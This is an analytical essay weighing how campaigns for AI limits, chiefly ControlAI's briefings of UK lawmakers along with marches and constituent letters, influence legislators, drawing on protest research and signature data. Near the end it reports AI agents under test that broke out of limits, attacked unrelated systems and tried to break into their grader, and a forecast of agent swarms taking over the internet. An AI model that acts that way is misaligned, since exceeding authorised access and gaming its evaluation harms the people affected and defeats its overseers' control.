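
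Wouters and Walgrave attribute the effect of numbers to politicians' interest in re-election. A larger crowd suggests a larger bloc of voters, and makes it more likely that people who stayed at home share its view. Unity helps because a politician can easily tell what a united crowd wants, and because a crowd that keeps to one message probably has a capable organisation behind it, which could mobilise against her or strike a bargain with her. The mere presence of a second demand, for peace in Syria, weakened the first. Disagreement with the second demand can't explain this, because no Belgian politician opposed peace in Syria.

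The effects are small. A march strong on all four qualities scored 6.4 for agreement, and one weak on all four scored 5.3. The scores were 5.3 and 4.2 for intended action, and 6.1 and 5.3 for importance. The politicians' existing views mattered far more. The researchers estimated that a French-speaking, left-wing specialist in asylum who fully favoured asylum-seekers would rate the protest's importance at 9.37, and that this politician's exact opposite would rate it at 2.99. Watching a report second instead of first lowered agreement by 0.61, more than any single one of the four qualities raised it.

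Still, the features of the march seemed to influence politicians whatever their background. The researchers checked 48 combinations of protest feature, politician's background and outcome, and the background did not significantly alter the effect in any of them. A sample of this size could miss moderate differences, but the researchers found no sign that only politicians who already sympathised responded.

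The experiment used protests about asylum, an issue on which Belgian politicians already had firm views. Wouters and Walgrave expect protests on newer issues to have more room to change minds, which is somewhat encouraging for campaigners on AI. But the experiment only compared strong marches with weak ones, so it can't show that a march of 500 is better than none. It also measured what politicians intended to do moments after watching, and politicians often don't act on their intentions.

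### Protesters with little to spare

A person who loses a day's pay to march gives stronger evidence of caring about an issue than one who had the day off, and a count of marchers misses that difference. Gause (2020), in *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, models this idea formally. In the model, a legislator wants to be re-elected but can't see how much an issue matters to each group of voters. Protest takes time and money and may be dangerous. A group with plenty of time and money can protest about almost anything, but a group with little of either will protest only when the issue matters greatly to it. People who care that much are also likely to punish a legislator who ignores them. In her book, *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, Gause concludes that legislators who want to be re-elected should favour the demands of the poorer group.

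The likelihood ratio from the first section shows why. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an issue matters enough to a group to change its votes. A well-off group would protest with probability 0.6 if the issue mattered that much and 0.3 if it did not, so a protest raises her estimate only to about 18 percent. A poor group would protest with probability 0.3 if the issue mattered that much and 0.01 if it did not, so its protest is rarer but raises her estimate to about 77 percent.

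Gause tested the argument on votes in Congress in the early and mid-1990s and on protests about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties that the New York Times reported. As she explains in Good Authority's *Black people have protested police killings for years*, research assistants recorded whether each House member voted for the demands of a protest in his or her own district during the same session. Legislators were 44 percent more likely to vote for the demands of Black protesters than for those of white protesters, 39 percent more likely for Latino than for white protesters, and 32 percent more likely for low-income protesters than for richer ones. Schmidt's *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest* gives similar figures from Gause's book of 46, 40 and 32 percent.

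These protests weren't randomly assigned, so Black voters may have protested most in districts where they had already helped a sympathetic legislator win. A chapter of *The Advantage of Disadvantage* partly addresses this problem by comparing legislators of different parties, races and degrees of electoral safety. These differences changed how strongly legislators favoured low-resource protesters but seldom reversed that preference. Legislators differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't fully resolve the problem.

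The result may not apply directly to AI. The protesters in Gause's data mostly wanted something for people like themselves, and legislators could reasonably assume that they knew their own grievances, whereas a person who marches against superintelligence is predicting a harm to everyone. But PauseAI reports that many of its British members had never taken part in grassroots campaigning before. By Gause's reasoning, this should count in their favour, because legislators learn little from seeing someone march about AI if that person marches about everything.

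### Public talk about AI and the attention of Congress

Both of those studies concern issues other than AI. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) asked whether public discussion of AI spread to Congress. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, the 1,477 tweets that members of Congress wrote about AI in the same years, and 5,773 articles from the New York Times. He counted them by week and fitted time-series models, which estimate how closely changes in one count go with changes in another.

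When tweets from the public rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), members of Congress sent 1.49 more tweets about AI that week than their usual 6.66, an increase of 22 percent. A similar rise in tweets from Congress was associated with only 2 percent more from the public. A second model, which included the preceding weeks and the newspaper, also showed Congress following the public.

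Schiff also sorted the messages by whether they framed AI in terms of innovation (economic growth), ethics (matters such as bias, rights and safety) or competition (mostly with China). Public discussion had a statistically significant link to discussion in Congress only for the innovation frame, where the increase was 20 percent. The increases of 13 percent for ethics and 4 percent for competition could each be due to chance.

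This is discouraging for campaigners who want AI restricted, because their warnings fall mostly under ethics. But the numbers alone don't prove that Congress ignores the public on ethics, since the gap between 13 and 20 percent could easily be due to chance.

The trends are more persuasive. The share of Congress's tweets about AI that used an ethics frame grew from almost none to about half in three years. Among the public, it grew only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Members of Congress probably picked up most of their interest in ethics from someone other than the people tweeting #AI. Experts and advocacy groups are plausible sources, which would support the view that legislators listen to expert warnings, but Schiff did not test this.

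Schiff is cautious about claiming that the public influenced Congress, since a news event could have prompted both to discuss AI. People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unusual sample of voters. All 535 members of Congress together sent fewer than seven tweets about AI in an average week, and a tweet shows at most that a member was paying attention to the subject. The data end three years before the release of ChatGPT, at a time when most voters had little reason to think about AI.

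### Personal letters and templates

Unlike a tweet, a letter to a legislator has an address that shows whether the writer can vote for her. But staff treat messages that constituents write themselves very differently from form messages, which a campaign writes for thousands of people to send. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how Congress works, staffers have long rated personal messages above form messages as a way to sway an undecided member. Offices often just count the form messages and send everyone the same reply.

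A conversation may do more than either. A former senior caseworker for a British MP has written that a talk with one well-informed constituent at an advice surgery, the MP's regular session for meeting local people, was more likely to change the MP's vote than an email. This is one person's experience, but it fits Gause's reasoning, because a constituent who spends a Friday evening in a waiting room has made more effort than one who clicks a button.

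*Mobilising support when the stakes are high* measures how much a campaign's prompting affects whether supporters contact their MPs. In 2019 it followed 119,362 supporters of Britain's main anti-Brexit organisation, all of whom had MPs who disagreed with them. The organisation sent some of them one of four emails urging them to write to their MP, and sent the others nothing. Of those emailed, 3.4 percent contacted their MP, compared with 0.1 percent of the others. As a result, MPs received 3,344 additional emails.

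An MP who knew these rates should take an unprompted letter more seriously than a prompted one. If one sympathiser in 1,000 writes unprompted and 34 in 1,000 write when a campaign asks them to, an unprompted letter suggests about 1,000 sympathisers and a prompted one only about 29. These numbers aren't reliable multipliers, because they come from one mailing list in an unusually bitter year, but the same logic applies to any campaign with an email tool. The experiment measured only whether people wrote, so it doesn't show whether any MP's position changed.

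Offices may also find it harder to tell personal letters from form emails. A language model can now write a thousand different letters from the same template, each with a local detail or two. If staff stop believing that someone spent half an hour on a personal letter, they will treat such letters more like form emails, including the ones constituents wrote themselves.

### Ten thousand emails and the Big Ask

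ControlAI offers supporters a tool for writing to their representatives. About a quarter of the more than 200,000 people on its mailing list are in the UK, and these UK subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by the spring of 2026. lgonza credits the emails alone with the signatures of about 5 to 10 of the 125 parliamentarians who had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. By comparison, roughly half of the undecided parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed in person went on to sign.

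Two members of Torchbearer Community wrote the assessment, and they have an interest in these figures. Their group collaborates with ControlAI, some of ControlAI's staff helped to found it, and ControlAI commented on a draft of the assessment. The two argue for funding ControlAI's briefings, so a low figure for email may help their case.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. An MP who received twenty emails and then agreed to a briefing presumably counts as a success for the briefing. But ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that constituents' use of the email tool increased as support in Parliament grew, so some emails may have reached MPs who already felt safe signing because of their colleagues' support.

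An MP's office may also notice a campaign only once it receives enough emails, which an average would not show. Ten thousand emails spread evenly over 650 MPs come to about 15 each over many months, which a busy caseworker would hardly notice, but several hundred to one MP on the same subject would be hard to miss.

In Britain, the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched its "Big Ask" campaign in May 2005 to demand a law that would bind the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions. According to lgonza, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, or some 300 for every MP. In all, 412 MPs (64 percent) signed an early day motion in support. MPs sign such motions to show their opinion, and the Commons hardly ever debates them. The government announced a Climate Change Bill eighteen months after the campaign's launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

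That is one signature for about every 485 letters, two to four times ControlAI's rate. But signing an early day motion commits an MP to very little, while ControlAI asks parliamentarians to associate themselves with a warning of human extinction. Friends of the Earth also had 120 to 150 staff and more than 100 allied organisations, and the public already accepted that climate change was a problem. ControlAI had about three people working on the UK Parliament, and most MPs had never considered its issue.

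It is uncertain how much the letters contributed to the Act. Friends of the Earth has a stronger claim to credit than most campaigns, because it wanted a binding national climate law when no country had one and got it within four years. But the Labour government also had a separate reason to act, because David Cameron, who became leader of the opposition seven months after the launch, was courting environmentally minded voters. The letters probably helped both parties see that such voters existed.

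Having many supporters doesn't by itself put pressure on legislators. In a 2023 climate campaign, Greenpeace trained 2,500 volunteers and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but its supporters sent 10,315 emails to parliamentary candidates, fewer than one for every twenty pledges.

### A march of about 300

In February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross, London. PauseAI counted about 300 people and Pull the Plug about 500. PauseAI calls it the largest protest purely about the risks of AI, and several large newspapers covered it.

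This march of 300 people was small by the standard of the Belgian experiment, where the weak version had about 500 people, "less than expected". Marches in London over the war in Gaza had drawn more than 300,000. There was fewer than one marcher for every two MPs, so most MPs could assume that none of their constituents had taken part.

The march's unity is harder to judge. PauseAI worries mainly about future systems that could surpass humans, and Pull the Plug mainly about harms that AI already causes. Each brought about half of the crowd. PauseAI was proud of the alliance because people with these two concerns have often been rivals. But an experiment by Wouters and Walgrave gives reason to doubt that the alliance impressed politicians more than two separate marches would have. Mixing two causes weakened a protest's effect about as much as cutting the crowd to a tenth of its size, and the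 alliance only doubled the crowd.

PauseAI does better on worthiness and commitment. It rules out violence, keeps its tone measured and has protested in London repeatedly since 2023. After the march, it planned another at least twice as large. However, commitment was the quality with the weakest effects in Belgium.

PauseAI has said that its British protests roughly double in size every seven months. At that rate, a crowd of 300 would take almost six years to reach 300,000. The trend is based on a handful of protests, and only the last one included Pull the Plug's supporters. The organiser has cautioned against treating the seven-month figure as precise.

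The branch's more practical aim is to have 20 volunteers in every constituency who would all go to see their MP, which would take 13,000 people. In early 2026 it had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who reliably came to events. The evidence on mail and personal contact suggests that 20 voters at an MP's surgery would probably worry that MP more than 300 strangers in King's Cross. A campaign of this size could already bring 20 voters to surgeries in a few marginal seats.

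### What large protests have achieved

To find out whether protests change politics, researchers have to separate the effect of a protest from that of the public mood that produced it. People march when their cause is already gaining support, so votes may shift afterwards even if the march had no effect. Some economists address this by comparing places where it rained unexpectedly on the day of a protest with similar places where it stayed dry. Unexpected rain keeps people at home but is unrelated to their political views.

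Andreas Madestam and three colleagues used this method to study the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009, at which conservatives protested against taxes and government spending. Republicans later won fewer votes in places where it had rained, a difference equal to about 1 percent of the population. Each additional protester was associated with about a dozen additional Republican votes. Members of Congress from places with dry rallies also voted more conservatively afterwards, though this result is less certain. Rain on hundreds of other dates rarely predicted votes as well as rain on the day of the rallies did, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

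A study of the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, found that people in places where it rained that day later supported environmental spending somewhat less, and that more babies were born there with birth defects about ten years later. Rain on other days was not linked to either outcome.

The method can give misleading results. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios applied it to the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 and found a gain for the Democrats. But rain about a month before the protests began had nearly the same apparent effect, and six of nine such checks on other periods were statistically significant, so something other than the protests may explain the gain. Researchers are also less likely to publish studies that find nothing, and with so few natural experiments, two or three unpublished studies of that kind would weaken the case considerably.

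The studies that withstand these objections make it likely that a large, peaceful protest can shift votes. They all concern nationwide American protests about causes that already had millions of sympathisers, so they are weak evidence about a protest by 300 people with a demand that most voters have never heard of. Most of them also did not study legislators. The nonprofit Social Change Lab, which is sympathetic to protest, reviewed the research in 2022 and had low confidence that protests change policymakers' beliefs.

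### Hunger strikes, blockades and violence

Some opponents of AI have used more drastic methods. In September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. Members of another group, Stop AI, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and accepted arrest.

A hunger strike is about the hardest way for a citizen to show concern, and few people would doubt the striker's sincerity. But a legislator learns little from it about how many other voters care, because in a country of many millions someone will go hungry for almost any cause. The strikers also addressed their demands to companies, which don't face elections.

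Blockades may affect whether legislators see protesters as worthy. In Belgium, broken windows and arrests lowered politicians' agreement with demonstrators by 0.38 points, but had no reliable effect on how important the politicians thought the protest was or whether they intended to act. A disruptive group may therefore keep a legislator's attention while losing her sympathy. A peaceful sit-in is much milder than breaking windows, so it would probably lose less sympathy.

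Violence does more damage. The political scientist Omar Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent civil rights protests in the 1960s and found that they lowered support for the Democrats among white voters by about 5 or 6 percentage points. In the American Sociological Association's *Protests with many participants and unified message most likely to influence politicians* (2017), Wouters similarly warned that violence in the United States would "burn bridges" because potential supporters in the other party could no longer back the protesters. That matters a great deal for campaigns for limits on AI, which need votes from both parties.

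Disruption can still help more moderate groups. In experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022, people who read about a radical faction with disruptive tactics became more supportive of a moderate faction with the same cause, which looked reasonable by comparison. The climate group Just Stop Oil seems to have had a similar effect when it disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. In surveys by Social Change Lab, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

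Both findings are about the general public, and both depend on people being able to tell the factions apart. Friends of the Earth had been a familiar name in Britain for half a century before climate protesters sat down on the M25 motorway. A congressional staffer who has just read about Stop AI protesters being arrested at OpenAI's offices, and then gets a meeting request from PauseAI, may well assume that the two groups are the same.

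## The view that lawmakers must be briefed one by one

An MP can learn from a march or a thousand emails that voters are worried about AI, but neither prepares her to explain the danger to a colleague. Advocates of direct briefing think this lack of understanding is the main obstacle. They believe most legislators have neither accepted nor rejected the warnings about superintelligence, because nobody has taken them through the argument. They therefore want campaigners to ask every legislator for a meeting, explain the problem and ask for a public commitment.

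ControlAI's UK programme is the best-documented attempt to brief lawmakers one by one. García Martínez and about two colleagues began it in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament.

### From a cold email to a public statement

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so ControlAI began writing to everyone, and more agreed to meet than she had expected. She wrote repeatedly to those who didn't answer. According to García Martínez, nobody was angry and some thanked her. At the end of each meeting, she tries to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

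She estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting a speech. Several said technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI. They were glad of a chance to ask "silly questions" about the risks, which they can't do with a letter in a newspaper.

She opens by quoting the 2023 statement on extinction risk, then hands over the list of signatories and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. If she made the claim herself, the parliamentarian would ask how AI could cause human extinction, and she, a stranger from a campaign group, would have to prove it from scratch in 45 minutes. Some parliamentarians recognise a name on the list, such as Bill Gates. They are then curious about why these people are worried, and she can start to explain how companies develop AI.

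She then makes her own arguments. She keeps them simple because a parliamentarian who signs will have to defend the decision without her, and needs arguments that are easy to repeat. She explains that developers "grow" an AI system from data instead of writing it line by line, so they can't fully explain what it does. She also argues that AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe before releasing them, just as engineers do before a bridge opens.

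The objections she meets are mostly practical. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Other people are defeatist and ask how governments could control AI when they can't even keep videos of suicides off the internet. She replies that this is a reason to act before companies release a technology. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any dangerous project. Some people assume that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

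Few of these objections challenge the technical claim that future systems could escape human control. The parliamentarians had little basis for challenging it, which makes them easier to persuade than a sceptical computer scientist. For the same reason, their agreement is not evidence that the danger is real.

Finally, García Martínez asks them to sign a statement. The text in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, declares that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and urges the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Early on, staffers and MPs who saw the text predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

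They were wrong, but the statement's wording makes it easier to sign than it sounds. A signatory affirms only that other people have warned of extinction, and Labour's 2024 manifesto had already promised the regulation it calls for. Signatories can also want different things. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who campaigns with ControlAI, says that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities as well as guardrails.

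### One in three, then one in two

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed. A year later lgonza put the share who signed at about 48.5 percent. The 125 supporters on 5 May 2026 included 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

All these figures come from ControlAI or its collaborators, but the signatures are easy to check because nearly all are public. In May 2026 the campaign's page listed 120 different people: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. The MPs included all four from Plaid Cymru and all four Greens elected in 2024, but only three Conservatives. Several former Conservative ministers in the Lords had also signed.

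The 48.5 percent success rate in meetings is harder to interpret because it covers only politicians who met ControlAI and did not yet support the campaign when the meeting began. It leaves out those who signed without a meeting and everyone who declined or ignored the invitation. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that the group approached all UK lawmakers. About 46 of the 650 MPs signed, and that 7 percent is as fair a summary of the programme as the 48.5 percent.

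The rate may also reflect a selection effect, because politicians who agree to a briefing may already be more favourable than those who decline. For example, a campaigner might invite 1,000 politicians, of whom 100 distrust technology companies enough to sign at the first request and 900 will never sign. If half of the first group and 6 percent of the second accept, she briefs 50 + 54 = 104 people. Fifty of them sign, which gives her a success rate of 48 percent even though she hasn't changed anyone's mind.

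ControlAI's briefings probably persuaded some parliamentarians, since many had barely heard of the issue. A campaign also gains by finding silent sympathisers and getting them to speak up. But the success rate alone doesn't show how many supporters were persuaded and how many already agreed.

The rise from one in three to about one in two also doesn't show that the briefings improved. If both rates were calculated the same way, and all of the 160 or so meetings counted, about 60 percent of the later meetings must have produced a signature. García Martínez may have become better at explaining the danger, but supporters had also begun to introduce her to colleagues, and people tend to introduce colleagues they think will agree.

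### Briefings assigned at random

A field experiment can avoid the selection effect because it randomly assigns people to real messages or meetings and records what they do. Nobody has published one on briefings about AI risk, but the political scientist Adam Zelizer has run several on other subjects in an American state legislature.

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer randomly assigned briefings on bills, so sympathetic legislators were no more likely than others to receive one. Legislators who were offered a briefing became more likely to co-sponsor the bill. This is good evidence that information delivered in person can change what a legislator does, which is the central claim of the direct-briefing view.

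His *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) reports two experiments on cue-taking between colleagues. Zelizer again gave policy information to randomly chosen legislators, but this time he also tracked their officemates, whose positions shifted too. Cues seemed to complement information rather than replace it, which is encouraging for a campaign that uses both.

Zelizer's experiments differed from ControlAI's programme. The legislators were deciding about ordinary state bills, and a politician risks less ridicule by co-sponsoring one of those than by signing a warning that mentions extinction. The experiments also took place in a single legislature, where members who shared offices saw each other constantly.

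ControlAI's account suggests that MPs took cues from colleagues. It reports that the first few supporters were the hardest to win because they thought taking a stance was risky. The number of supporters then grew steadily from about 10 to between 40 and 50, and faster after that, as supporters made introductions and MPs saw colleagues they trusted getting involved.

The published totals are partly consistent with this account. The campaign gained roughly 4 signatures a month up to mid-May 2025 and about 11 a month from then until December, when the total passed 100. García Martínez's briefings did not speed up in the same way. Between May 2025 and February 2026, she briefed fewer than 60 more parliamentarians, while the campaign gained at least 75 signatures. Unless her colleagues held many briefings without her, some people must have signed without a briefing or long after one.

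Emails from constituents probably explain only a few of these signatures. Cue-taking could plausibly explain many of the others, but so could the news, since AI systems were improving quickly and García Martínez herself mentions public anger over sexualised deepfakes.

The acceleration was temporary, and growth slowed after December. The total rose from 100 to 125 in about five months, or 5 a month, and at the end of July Ahmed was still reporting "more than 125". The slowdown is not surprising if the most willing politicians had already signed, and ControlAI was by then also working on legislation.

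Zelizer's results don't support a turning point at 40 to 50 supporters either. If every three new supporters bring in one more colleague, steady briefings will produce more signatures, but still at a steady rate. For support to accelerate at a certain number, many politicians would have to be waiting for that many signatures. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this process in 1978, with each person joining once enough others have. García Martínez's remark about the risk to early supporters fits his model, but the 40 to 50 is her own estimate in hindsight, and nobody has measured how many colleagues must sign before a nervous MP will.

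### Eight other campaigns

In June 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent political history. They declared their ties to ControlAI as a conflict of interest and invited criticism, and their choices about what to count deserve scrutiny.

Two of the eight campaigns did not recruit parliamentarians. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge was for local councillors, and Greenpeace's was for voters. Three others recruited over many years or asked for much less, such as membership of an all-party group. The paper compares ControlAI most closely with Zero Hour, a small organisation that has sought support for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. The People's Pledge for an EU referendum is also a useful comparison because its main phase was about as short as ControlAI's.

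| Campaign | All supporters | MPs | Months | All supporters a month | MPs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | About 46 | 16 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 192 | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

ControlAI recruited supporters twice as fast as Zero Hour overall, but it recruited MPs no faster. The People's Pledge recruited MPs two and a half times as fast as either. ControlAI's advantage over Zero Hour comes from peers, who don't answer to voters, and from members of the devolved legislatures, which have no power over the law ControlAI wants. Both kinds of supporter are useful, especially peers, who can amend bills, but the elected government has most reason to notice the signatures of MPs.

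ControlAI's rate also depends on the start date. The comparison counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first requests for signatures to September and systematic briefing to November. Counting from September lowers the rate to about 2.3 MPs a month. On the other hand, Zero Hour's figure is an average over five and a half years. A fair comparison would use Zero Hour's first 16 months, but that figure isn't given.

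Their claim that ControlAI used fewer resources than any comparable campaign conflicts with their own table. The table lists about three people for ControlAI's parliamentary work and one or two for Zero Hour's, though Zero Hour could also call on more than 75,000 registered supporters. The People's Pledge had four to six staff in total, compared with ControlAI's nine to fifteen.

The figures suggest that ControlAI recruited MPs at an ordinary speed under unusually hard conditions, which is still a good result for a new organisation, though not a record. It recruited them as fast as Zero Hour did, on a subject that most of them had hardly thought about. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press.

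### Debates, an amendment and a bill

ControlAI's supporters began to act in Parliament in the winter of 2025. Hansard (2025), Parliament's official record, records a debate on AI safety on 10 December in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Iqbal Mohamed, the MP who opened it, was not on ControlAI's published list, so the campaign can't take credit for every debate on the subject.

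The campaign can more plausibly take credit for two debates in the Lords, both of which its signatories opened. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. He called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and cited a warning about autonomous AI from the head of MI5, the domestic security service (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026).

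Debates of this kind end with a minister's reply and no vote, but they also inform people who don't attend. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the first debate gave peers who had never met ControlAI a neutral account of the risks.

On 18 March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. It would also have required the minister to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

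Members of the Lords later proposed similar shutdown powers for the same bill, which suggests that the Commons had not adopted NC12. The government rejected the idea. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" because others could still develop or misuse the systems abroad.

Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the human authorities in charge. As Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains, the bill would create criminal offences, let the government restrict the "precursors" of such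 systems and oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

The bill is unusually easy to attribute to the campaign, which wrote its text. But Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills very rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026) reported the same day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that ministers would not support the bill, though they were "exploring" narrower action on threats to national security.

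Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, asking him to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). ControlAI's original statement had about 93 supporters at Westminster, so the letter attracted about three-quarters as many despite making a much more drastic demand. Some of its signatories, such as the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, had not backed the original statement.

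The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first proper debate, was due on 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it would probably not go much further.

On 19 November, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and another ControlAI signatory, led a debate in the main Commons chamber and called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes it as the first debate there on the subject.

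### What the government has proposed

Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his response: a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20, a new Cabinet committee chaired by him, and help from the government's AI Security Institute for companies that want independent tests. He wants developers to report incidents and let outside experts check their work, but he presented these as principles for an international agreement.

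By early December 2026, the government had not proposed the binding regulation that ControlAI's signatories had asked for. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with attacks on essential services, brings data centres into scope and requires operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it does not limit what AI developers may build. Westminster Brief reports that another minister, when pressed to go beyond voluntary commitments, pointed to existing rules on the use of AI and to new powers over chatbots.

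Burnham committed to half of what the 70 parliamentarians had requested, an international effort through the G20, but did not adopt their goal of a ban. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before he arrived, and the letter may have helped, though two other events are more likely explanations. A cyberattack that had probably used AI tools had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and the AI Security Institute had written to him on 29 November to warn of a loss of control. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough credits these two events with finally getting Burnham "truly exercised".

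Parliament's committees were also responding to events. On 4 September, the science committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with questions about OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, Narayan described several such incidents in a statement to MPs (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Briefings may have prepared some MPs to understand these incidents, but no one has compared the reactions of briefed and unbriefed MPs.

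Even a minister convinced of the risk may not want what ControlAI wants. LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reports that Narayan, asked in December about the possibility of human extinction, said he was "incredibly worried about it". In an earlier reply to the Lords, which Westminster Brief also carries, a minister had left open whether superintelligence was achievable at all. But Narayan went on to argue that Britain would be safer in the long run if it built the technology itself, according to its own values.

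### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has begun using the same method abroad. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, according to lgonza. Andrea credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Andrea says the witnesses included two people from ControlAI, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

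One person's success in reaching so many lawmakers suggests that the method can work without García Martínez and outside Westminster. The hearings are evidence that legislators are paying attention. But a committee that hears from several allied campaigners may learn a lot about their argument and less about how many other experts share it. ControlAI's claim to have caused the hearings rests on its own account, and Canadian legislators could have been reacting to the same news as everyone else.

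In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their own bill to ban superintelligence. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quotes Sanders as crediting scientists with developing the bill. He may have had other help, but his account does not support crediting ControlAI.

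Unlike in Britain, ControlAI mostly briefs staff in Washington, so whether a member of Congress ever hears the argument depends on what an aide passes on. Of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings in Britain, 126 were with parliamentarians themselves.

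## The view that these campaigns deserve little trust

Campaigners use letters, marches and briefings to ask a legislator to act on a claim she can't check herself. Sceptics think she should be much slower to do so, but they differ on why. Some think the danger is imaginary. Others think it may be real but expect limits to make matters worse. A third group mostly distrusts the campaigners.

### Names in place of evidence

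Within days of the pause letter in March 2023, the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank, objected that the letter gave no evidence for the "existential risk" it described. Lawmakers generally ignored the letter, according to TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*. When a reporter asked about it, the White House replied that the government already had a process for dealing with AI risks.

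A list of signatories doesn't show whether they are right, and it gives a legislator no way to test their claims. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI. A year later he told Politico that fear was not enough to legislate on, and that he would need to know what harm a law was supposed to stop.

Campaigners can now answer that question better than they could then. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. A legislator can read the investigation and question the people who wrote it. Also in July, Lieu himself introduced a bill to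 require companies to maintain a way to shut down advanced systems.

The attack is good evidence that AI agents can pursue a goal in ways nobody authorised, but some campaigners infer much more from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He is extrapolating from the attack, so a legislator who accepts this forecast is again relying mainly on his judgment.

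### Hype and present harms

Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the same think tank, told TechTarget that the pause letter "only feeds into AI hype" and would distract policymakers from making AI systems safe. That distraction is a serious problem for offices as short of time as those in Congress and Westminster. An aide who spends the afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on software that is already rejecting job applicants unfairly.

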